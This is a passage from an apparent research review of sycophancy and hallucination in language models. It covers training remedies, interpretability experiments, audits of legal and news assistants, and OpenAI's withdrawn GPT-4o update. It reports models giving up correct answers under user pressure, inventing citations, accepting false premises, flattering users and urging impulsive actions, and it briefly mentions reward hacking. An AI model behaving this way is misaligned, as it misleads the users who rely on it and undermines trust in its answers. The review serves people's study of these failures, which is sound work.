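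This training works only if the model can judge the claim by itself. Otherwise, the correct replies look random to the model, and it may learn to agree or disagree at random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every claim that the model had judged wrongly when no opinion was stated. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. With it, the model rejected almost all false sums that a user endorsed, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, always agreed with the false sums after training, probably because it had only guessed correctly on the claims that were kept. On questions of opinion, models of all sizes repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

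The hotel limit would fail this filter, because the model hasn't learned it. To train a retrieval-grounded assistant this way, a developer would have to include the policy in each example so that the model could determine who was right.

The model also learns from the data to give a user's word no weight, because the professors in the data are equally likely to endorse true and false claims. In the Bayesian example from the first section, the employee's claim raised the probability of $250 from 2% to about 20%. An assistant that gave the employee's claim no weight would stay at 2% and have little reason to mention that the policy might have changed.

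In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang (2026) tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was usually well established before preference training began. Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of this when training PaLM-8B to follow instructions made it repeat users' opinions 26.0% more often. Correcting only the preference data would therefore leave much of the sycophancy uncorrected.

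*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that flip rates mix up how far a claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training changes firmness far more. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 4 to 1, and a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 10. The model then favours the wrong answer by 10 to 4. If training raises the initial odds to 20 to 1, the same claim leaves the right answer ahead by 20 to 10. The flip disappears although the claim has as much influence as before. If the firmly held answer is wrong, a correction of the same strength will also fail.

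### Training without an answer key

Wei and colleagues' method required knowing which claims were true. Consistency training instead takes the model's own answer to the neutral question and trains the model to give that answer when the user adds an opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash this way in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Matching the model's outputs and matching its internal activations worked equally well. A later version, described in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), pairs a teacher that sees the plain question with a student that also sees a user promoting a wrong option.

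Consistency training preserves a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and it doesn't always reduce agreement. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the methods it tested consistently amplified sycophancy, although they suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The paper suggests that agreement is a coherent strategy that models apply in similar ways, so making them more consistent reinforces it. The choice of target answer probably matters a great deal, because the answer to a neutral question is a much safer target than one that already reflects the user's view. Even with a good target, the training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow, according to the title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026).

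The strongest recent alternative to Wei and colleagues' data may be a reward that also needs no answer key. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for eliciting honest survey answers. The model replies to the same true/false question many times, with the user's opinion included. Each reply gives an answer and a prediction of how the other replies will divide. An answer earns

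log(actual share of replies / predicted share of replies)

plus a score for the accuracy of the reply's own prediction.

Suppose 40% of replies reject the user's false claim and 60% accept it, but every reply includes a prediction that 25% will reject it and 75% will accept it. Rejecting the claim scores log(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47, while accepting it scores log(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22. Rejection scores higher, even though it is less common, because it is more common than predicted. A majority vote would have rewarded agreement with the user.

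On the researchers' true/false benchmark, the flip rate under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The new method did better than SMART, which trains models on successful chains of reasoning, but only about as well as fine-tuning on data like Wei and colleagues'. It needs no labels but requires considerably more computing. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), which introduced SMART, found that SMART clearly beat supervised fine-tuning.

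The theory behind the reward treats the replies as rational agents that share background beliefs. The reward is meant to elicit what the model believes, which may not be true. If the model lacks the hotel limit, honest replies won't supply it. Mytsyk and colleagues also found that a simpler scheme without predictions worked, and they conjecture that the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers more.

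### Training for warmth

Training can also increase agreement unintentionally. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

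The warm models made more errors even when users stated no belief. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The overall estimate, adjusted for task and model, was 7.43 points.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was about seven points with neutral users, so the false belief added roughly four. Emotions also widened the gap, which was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness but no false belief.

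The researchers checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the estimate only to 6.99 points. Most of the models did about as well as before on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, though Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one test. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase in errors. However, the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth.

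The models answered from memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warm assistant would abandon a travel policy in its prompt. The models are also old, and commercial developers may use training that better preserves accuracy. But the result is a strong reason to re-test factual answers after a change meant to affect only tone.

### What one remedy does to the other failure

In the warmth experiment, errors increased with both neutral users and mistaken ones. This is evidence that one kind of training can worsen both fabrication and agreement, but not that a remedy for one will improve the other. The errors with neutral users included repeated myths and wrong medical choices, not all of which are fabrications.

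Most studies of remedies tested only for the problem they were meant to fix. Tian and colleagues scored biographies and medical answers, and Chen and colleagues measured false claims, abstentions and general ability, but neither tested whether the model resists a user who insists on a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues tested only agreement with users' opinions and with false sums, where the model chooses whether to agree and has little room to invent anything.

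Chen and colleagues' reward could, in principle, reduce both fabrication and sycophancy. If the employee insists on $250 and the checker has the policy, an answer confirming $250 contradicts the policy and receives no reward. But "I'm not sure" gets the same reward as the correct answer, "$180", so training might teach the model to express unnecessary doubt instead of agreeing.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* covers the side effects of training against agreement most fully, although it doesn't measure abstention or check replies for invented claims. The study tested four small open models on misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer.

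The researchers then used DPO to train models to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong ones when given evidence, or both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Abandoned" means right answers the model gave up under pressure, and "corrected" means wrong answers it fixed after being given the reference note.

| Questions | Pressure training: abandoned | Pressure training: corrected | Joint training: abandoned | Joint training: corrected |
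|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much worse at correcting its wrong answers on fact-checking and arithmetic. Some of the loss on fact-checking may be less serious than it looks. The original model had abandoned 91% of its right answers on that task under pressure, and because the task has so few possible verdicts, some of its corrections may have come from the same readiness to switch.

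Joint training removed most of the conflict for this model but was less successful for others. Across the four models and four sets of questions, it met the researchers' standard for improving both behaviours in 10 of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B improved on both in only one of the four sets. Before training, it abandoned just 17% of its right answers, and training against pressure made it abandon more on every set.

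The study also recorded accuracy before any challenge, which is its closest measure of fabrication. Training against pressure produced 16 changes in this accuracy, which ranged from −8.5 to +7.8 points and averaged about −0.2. On this evidence, teaching a model to resist users does not reliably reduce or increase its errors on neutral questions.

Instructions can have a similar side effect to training. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts that told frontier models not to be sycophantic towards the user. The prompts reduced sycophancy, but they also made the models less likely to accept answers from sources described as reliable. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). The later section on measurements inside models covers whether shared weights explain this link.

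However, reducing harmful agreement doesn't have to make a model worse at accepting valid corrections. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), fine-tuning models that answer questions about audio recordings greatly reduced harmful agreement, and in many settings it also made them better at accepting valid corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the measured trade-off depends on how much a model may write before answering. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake. A test that allows only a brief reply may therefore exaggerate the trade-off.

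The reference notes in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by rejecting opinions and accepting anything presented as a note. An assistant trained that way would adopt the new limit from a genuine memo, but also $250 from a forged one. To teach the difference, joint training would have to include false, outdated and irrelevant documents, with clues such as dates and origins that show which to trust.

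## Measurements inside the model

Instructions that made frontier models less sycophantic also made them less likely to accept answers from reliable sources. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether one internal process causes both changes, so they look for the parts of a model that contribute to a behaviour, alter them, and check what else changes. Their results suggest weakly that hallucination and sycophancy have separate causes, and more strongly that sycophancy shares a cause with accepting good evidence.

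### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When an assistant answers a question about the hotel limit, attention heads can carry both the policy's $180 and the employee's $250 to the answer.

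To find a direction linked to sycophancy, researchers run a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user states a mistaken belief. They record the activations h at the same layer in both runs and average the difference:

v = average of (h with the belief − h without it)

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a reply is sycophantic. Both methods find correlations, so they may pick up something incidental, such as the words "I believe".

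An intervention is a better test. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates its answer,

h′ = h + γv

where the sign of γ decides whether the push is towards the behaviour or away from it. Patching copies activations from one run into another, and pruning sets selected weights to zero. If the behaviour changes while unrelated abilities stay the same, the altered part probably helps to produce it. The choice of part matters. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering attention heads was the best way to stop models abandoning correct answers, while steering the layers' other main component sometimes did worse than no steering.

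These methods need access to a model's activations or weights. Outside researchers have that access only for open models, so almost none of the internal evidence comes from the assistants that most people use.

### When an opinion displaces the answer

If fabrication comes from missing knowledge and sycophancy does not, a sycophantic model should show signs of having the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for such signs in seven models with about 7 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without the user stating a belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. When the user did so, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average.

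The researchers then took the activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and calculated which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Over roughly the first ten of its 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead in the version of the prompt where the user stated no belief, while the user's answer pulled ahead in the version where they stated one.

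In these measurements, the right answer never gained a clear lead once the user had stated a belief, so the user's opinion seems to have kept the model from favoring the right answer in the first place. The paper's title suggests instead that the model settles on the right answer and then discards it. Still, the model didn't simply lack the knowledge, because it could often answer the same questions correctly when the user gave no opinion.

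Wang and colleagues also patched activations at layer 32. Copying them from the neutral run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is the last layer, so this swap is close to swapping the answer itself and is weak evidence of where the behaviour begins.

Wang and colleagues' internal measurements help explain why a user's claim to expertise has so little effect, a result Seo and colleagues also found. The model's activations were almost the same whether users called themselves beginners or claimed advanced expertise, and sycophancy rates varied by at most 4.4 percentage points. The activations for "I believe" and "they believe" differed much more, and the first-person version led to 13.6% more sycophancy on average.

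*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers more direct evidence that models detect the error. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then ranked them again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. In the median model, the two lists shared 67% of their top heads. Turning off the shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The shared heads seem to carry a signal that a claim is false, which helps the model disagree with a mistaken user.

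The evidence is weaker for some of the other models. Qwen3-8B also kept its accuracy when Pandey turned off the heads, but that accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing on true-or-false statements. In models with 70 billion parameters, turning off the heads was not a useful test, probably because other components carried the same signal.

The error signal can remain after training reduces sycophancy. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 cut sycophancy tenfold in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the shared heads remained. Pandey's preference training to reduce sycophancy cut it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but a probe detected the signal about as well as before. Fine-tuning may therefore work partly by changing how the rest of the model uses the signal.

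Neither study gave its models documents. A model can recognize $250 as an error only if it has something to compare it with, and for a private hotel limit that has to be the policy. Without the policy, the model has no correct answer for $250 to displace, so none can be recovered from inside it.

### Separate corrections on patient records

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B and a smaller medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, with a patient's hospital record in the prompt. They built one correction for hallucination and another for sycophancy, and measured how much the two interfered with each other.

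The researchers learned each correction from pairs of replies to the same question about the same record. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet. The assistant refuses to confirm an allergy to naproxen in one reply, and in the other it tells the user that the record shows one. The researchers looked for attention heads whose activations distinguished the two kinds of reply, kept those whose removal reduced the unwanted behaviour, and calculated a steering direction for each head they kept.

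Two detectors read the user's latest message and decide how much of each correction to apply:

h′ = h + a_H × g_H × d_H + a_S × g_S × d_S

Here H stands for hallucination and S for sycophancy, d is the steering direction, a is a fixed strength, and g is the detector's reading between 0 and 1. When both readings are 0, the model runs unchanged.

Tripathi and colleagues measured the separation between the two corrections in four ways, each scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the average of the two geometric measures, which compare directions and the wider sets of activations around them. This average can be calculated from the other published scores.

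| Measure of separation | Gemma-3-12B | MedGemma-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Use of different attention heads | 85.7 | 97.6 |
| Geometry (average of two measures) | 86.7 | 85.5 |
| Effect on one behaviour without disturbing the other | 50.0 | 79.3 |
| Overall score | 77.3 | 87.0 |

The overall scores make the separation look stronger than it is, because high values on the first two rows can easily arise by chance. MedGemma's hallucination correction used only four heads, and two small sets chosen at random from the hundreds in a model would seldom overlap. Two random directions with 256 dimensions, the same number as MedGemma's, would be almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√256 ≈ 0.06.

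Perpendicular directions can even control the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In one model, the best of these had 68% of the effect of a direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy, and in another it had 98%, although the two were not very similar. The paper therefore treats low similarity as evidence that directions are geometrically separate, but not as proof that they work through separate mechanisms.

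The table's third row is the most informative because it measures what happens to the answers. Gemma's score of 50 means that correcting one behaviour still affected the other.

The corrections worked well as a practical remedy. Each model went through 600 sequences of four increasingly insistent messages, ending with a claim that a named doctor had verified the wrong fact. Without steering, MedGemma gave in during 570 of them. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 sequences and give in sooner in 12. Gemma held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48. Holding out longer includes giving in at the fourth message instead of the first, so not all of the improved sequences ended with the right answer. On ordinary questions, the steered and unsteered answers were nearly identical.

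The results are less informative about hallucination because the prompts used to test it also contain false claims from the user. In one example, the record lists a patient under Medicine. In the hallucination prompt, the user claims that the patient is under Endocrinology and adds, "Your answer saying Medicine is wrong." In the sycophancy prompt, the user makes the same claim and adds, "Change your answer and agree with me." A model that switches to Endocrinology is sycophantic in both cases, because the user supplied the answer and the record contradicts it. The two corrections may therefore distinguish messages that state a falsehood from messages that demand agreement.

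A proper test of hallucination would ask neutral questions that the record doesn't answer and count the invented replies. The corrections would probably do little on such questions, because the detectors respond to a false claim or pressure in the user's message. On ordinary questions, the detectors triggered the hallucination correction only about 4% of the time and the sycophancy correction about 2%. If an assistant without the travel policy invented a $200 limit in reply to a neutral question, for example, nothing would trigger the correction.

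The detectors also fail to distinguish justified objections from false ones. In 100 tests, the researchers inserted a wrong answer into the conversation and had the user ask the model to recheck the record. MedGemma's hallucination detector averaged 0.993, almost its maximum, although the user was right. The model rejected information supported by the record in only two of the tests. But the record contained the right answer throughout, and no user supplied a newer document that changed it.

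### Leading models with the record in the prompt

Tripathi and colleagues also compared 20 model configurations on ten records at five levels of pressure. A score of 1 means the model kept to the record every time.

| Model | Sycophancy prompts, lowest pressure | Sycophancy prompts, highest pressure | "Hallucination" prompts, highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
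| Gemma-3-12B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, steered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, steered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The leading models scored at or near the maximum, and steering brought the two small models close to them. This is good evidence that strong models can stick to a document that plainly states the answer, but weak evidence of how rarely they fail, because a model that gave in on a quarter of such records would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a failure. Even o4-mini, a much older OpenAI model, got a perfect score, so the questions were too easy to rank the best models. They also don't show how those models would handle a record that needs interpretation.

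### Several kinds of agreement

It is harder to tell whether sycophancy is separate from hallucination if sycophancy is several things. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a wrong user, agreeing with a right user and praising the user each correspond to a distinct set of activations. A model can distinguish the first two only if it has some access to the right answer. For a question about a hotel limit, it would need the policy.

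Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with adopting the user's opinion. They trained a probe to recognise one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other. Each probe's score is how often it would rank a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on facts scored only 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the one trained on opinions. The steering directions for the two kinds were also similar in Gemma (a cosine of 0.84) but slightly opposed in Llama (−0.11). Two models of similar size can therefore represent the same behaviours differently, and a separation found in one may not exist in another.

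Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, classified agreement by its apparent motive. They told Gemma-2-9B to play three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to gain approval, or to avoid conflict, and put each in the same 948 situations. An AI judge reading only the replies identified the persona 57.8% of the time, but probes on the model's activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onward.

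Perfect separation is unsurprising when each persona has a different system prompt, because activations reflect the text the model has read. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without personas, using situations written to provoke each kind of agreement, and the probe still reached 96.7%. Those situations also differed in wording, and the researchers accept that the probes may be detecting regularities in the text.

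Their experiments on attention heads showed less separation between the three modes, which used largely the same heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none mattered specifically for seeking approval or avoiding conflict. Distinct activations can thus come from mostly shared components. Pandey similarly found that facts and opinions used overlapping heads but nearly perpendicular directions.

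Whether two behaviours appear to have "separate mechanisms" can depend on whether researchers compare attention heads, activation directions, or the effects of changing them. Only comparing the effects shows whether a fix for one behaviour will affect the other.

### Users, sources and audiences

In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues argue that a model yields to a mistaken user through the same process by which it accepts a correction from a textbook. If so, a sycophantic model gives the user's word too much weight.

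The first experiment tested whether the user has special influence. Two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 received difficult multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or reference work than when it came from the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed third party. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

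In another test, the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is encouraging for assistants whose documents contradict the user, but the source in these prompts was a single sentence, such as a claim that a professor had given the answer.

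A lookup tool's result was among the most persuasive kinds of evidence, but for most models, a user's report that the tool had returned that answer was nearly as persuasive. "I looked it up, and the policy page says $250" may therefore be much more persuasive than "I'm sure it's $250", even if the user never opened the page.

The researchers also tested whether models agree in order to please the reader. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. However, the prompts in both conditions said that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed any incentive to please. A habit of agreement learned from human ratings could also persist when the user won't see the answer.

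Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, give the audience a larger role in sycophancy. They found internal features that respond when a model is addressing someone, then strengthened or weakened them. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma-2-9B raised the model's score for validating users in personal conflicts from 0.50 to 0.81. The effect on factual answers was smaller. With the feature strengthened, the model abandoned 85% of its correct answers after a challenge, up from 75%. Weakening the feature lowered the share only to 74%.

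Sun and colleagues conclude that steering these features changes sycophancy only after post-training. But the biggest drop in abandoned answers, from 48% to 29%, occurred in a Llama model that had no post-training. Their results fit an account in which having an audience matters a good deal for emotional validation and less for factual answers.

### What an adoption rate includes

Shapira and colleagues report that Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. These rates don't measure sycophancy alone, because each averages over questions on which the user suggested the right answer and an equal number on which the user suggested a wrong one. The researchers included the right suggestions to test whether models that resist users also resist useful corrections.

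The averages still limit the possible sycophancy rates. Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 56% of the wrong suggestions, because its average was 78% and it could not have adopted more than 100% of the correct ones. Opus 5 could have adopted between 0% and 42% of the wrong suggestions.

When the suggestions came from a reliable source, Opus 5 accepted 27% of them and Sonnet 5 accepted 98%. Opus 5 rejected too many correct suggestions, accepting at most 54% of them even if it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the correct suggestions and at least 96% of the wrong ones, so it hardly distinguished between them, though a model that can't check a reliable source has good reason to follow it.

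These tests included no documents and allowed only a single letter as a reply. When Tripathi and colleagues put the patient's record in the prompt, Sonnet 5 never gave in. Those questions were also easier, but the contrast suggests that a model that defers heavily to users when it answers from memory can still keep to the correct answer when the prompt contains it.

### Removing a thousand weights

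A difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 might only mean that one was more certain of its first answers. To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues pruned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 prompts on which each model had given in to a user and estimated how much each weight contributed. If ℓ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

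−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

For example, a weight of 0.02 with a slope of −0.5 gives 0.01, so removing it should make the sycophantic reply about 1% less likely. The researchers kept the weights that seemed important for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. They removed the 1,000 highest-ranked of the remaining weights, about one in ten million.

For the same kinds of user message, the share of answers that changed fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. It also fell for new questions and new forms of pressure. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect.

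The pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although no such sources appeared in the examples used to choose which weights to prune. The table shows how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 multiplies them by about 38.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
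|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the response to helpful corrections fell by 53% and the response to mistaken users fell by 35%. In Qwen, they fell by 25% and 42% respectively. The two behaviours are connected in both models, but the Qwen result suggests that a remedy can reduce the response to mistaken users more than the response to helpful corrections.

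Shapira and colleagues then selected weights again, using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, they got 70% of the same weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the overlap is nearly half of what they could expect from a perfect match. The overlap with weights chosen for recalling facts was about 1%.

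This is the strongest internal evidence that sycophancy and useful updating share a cause, but that cause may be narrow. Both sets of prompts used multiple-choice questions, and many claims in both named an option. Some of the shared weights might merely help a model pick an option that the prompt endorsed. The comparison with factual recall doesn't rule this out, because the recall questions had neither options nor claims.

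Pruning barely affected other uses of the prompt. Accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a supplied passage, went from 85.0% to 84.4% in Llama and from 82.2% to 82.6% in Qwen. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples. The pruned weights may therefore matter much less for finding the hotel limit in a policy than for giving up an answer when someone contradicts it.

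The intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise or emotional validation. This fits the evidence that there are several kinds of sycophancy, so a remedy for factual errors may leave flattery unchanged.

### An assistant built to follow its context

The two main results are compatible because they come from comparing different pairs of behaviours. Tripathi and colleagues compared sycophancy with what they call hallucination, while Shapira and colleagues compared sycophancy with following evidence. A model could use one process to fill gaps in its knowledge and another to revise its answers, whether out of sycophancy or in response to evidence.

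*H-Neurons* (2025) challenges the view that hallucination and sycophancy are separate inside models. It identified neurons associated with hallucination and found that amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon right answers when challenged, and obey harmful requests. The paper attributes all of these behaviors to a general tendency to over-comply. That would give hallucination and sycophancy a common internal source, just as *Epistemic Traps* describes both with the same equations. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that *H-Neurons* never directly measured whether the same neurons recur across tasks. The question remains open because the best evidence that the two are separate came from prompts that mixed them.

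The connection between sycophancy and updating matters more for a retrieval-grounded assistant, because its purpose is to revise its answers in light of supplied text. The employee's message is part of that text, so training a model to follow its context more readily could also make it follow the employee, unless the training teaches it to tell sources apart. Such training is possible, since post-training increased the influence of documents relative to that of users in the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026. Steering or pruning that weakens the response to every claim, by contrast, could block genuine updates.

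Developers should therefore test any such correction with a genuine memo that arrives after the assistant has answered, and preserve information about where each claim came from. When an employee reports that the policy page lists $250, the assistant can treat the report as a reason to retrieve the page again, and base its answer on the figure there.

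## Deployed assistants and repeated tests across model releases

Outside researchers can rarely steer or prune the model behind a commercial assistant, but they can use the product as a customer would and grade its answers. Such audits test everything between the user and the model, including the search tool, stored memories and the developer's hidden instructions. Repeating a test on later releases shows whether a failure found in older models still occurs.

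### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell assistants that answer from their own databases of cases and statutes. According to *AI on Trial*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), these companies claimed that their tools "avoid" hallucinations but offered no hard evidence and did not precisely define "hallucination". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

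The researchers registered about 200 questions in advance. Some concerned general doctrine, simple facts, or rules that differ between jurisdictions or had recently changed. Others assumed something false about the law. They judged whether each answer was correct and whether its citations supported it, then combined the two judgments.

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Accurate | A correct answer whose citations support it |
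| Incomplete | A refusal, or a correct answer without the citations it needs |
| Hallucinated | A wrong answer, or a false claim that a source supports the answer |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, compared with 33% for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 17% for Lexis+ AI. These differences do not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may also have used different models and instructions.

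A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. A lawyer comparing only hallucination rates would have missed this difference.

The study's "hallucinated" category also includes cases where a tool accepted a user's mistake. One question put to Ask Practical Law AI was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States, when she had in fact joined the majority. The tool accepted the false premise and added more false information about the case, like the assistant that confirms $250 and invents a section 4.2 to support it. Lexis+ AI and GPT-4 often corrected false premises. The study did not also ask each of these questions without the false premise,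 so it cannot show how many errors the premises caused.

These rates come from tests run in May 2024 and are too old to describe current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them to later versions. The same article discusses a court case in which someone apparently used one of these tools after August 2025, so the tools' reliability is still in question. But a single case cannot show how often errors occur, because nobody reports the correct answers.

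### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a larger audit in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

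The 45% includes answers that graders marked down for missing attributions, poor context or opinion presented as fact, so it is not a rate of false answers. An answer that gives the right election result but links to a page that doesn't contain it would count as a failure, as it would under the legal study's rules.

The journalists collected the answers in spring 2025, several model generations ago. They asked for news and did not dispute the answers, so the audit provides a good deal of evidence about sourcing in the products of that time but very little about sycophancy.

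### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and released it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Most of this is emotional validation rather than agreement on a checkable fact, but the causes OpenAI identifies could also affect factual answers.

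OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

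For example, suppose the main signal favours an answer that corrects the user, while user ratings favour one that agrees.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With a 20% weight on ratings, correcting the user gets a higher reward than agreeing. At 30%, agreeing gets a slightly higher reward, so training starts to favor it. A developer who checked each signal separately would find no change, because only the weighting is different.

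Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. But none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. The only evidence against release was that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

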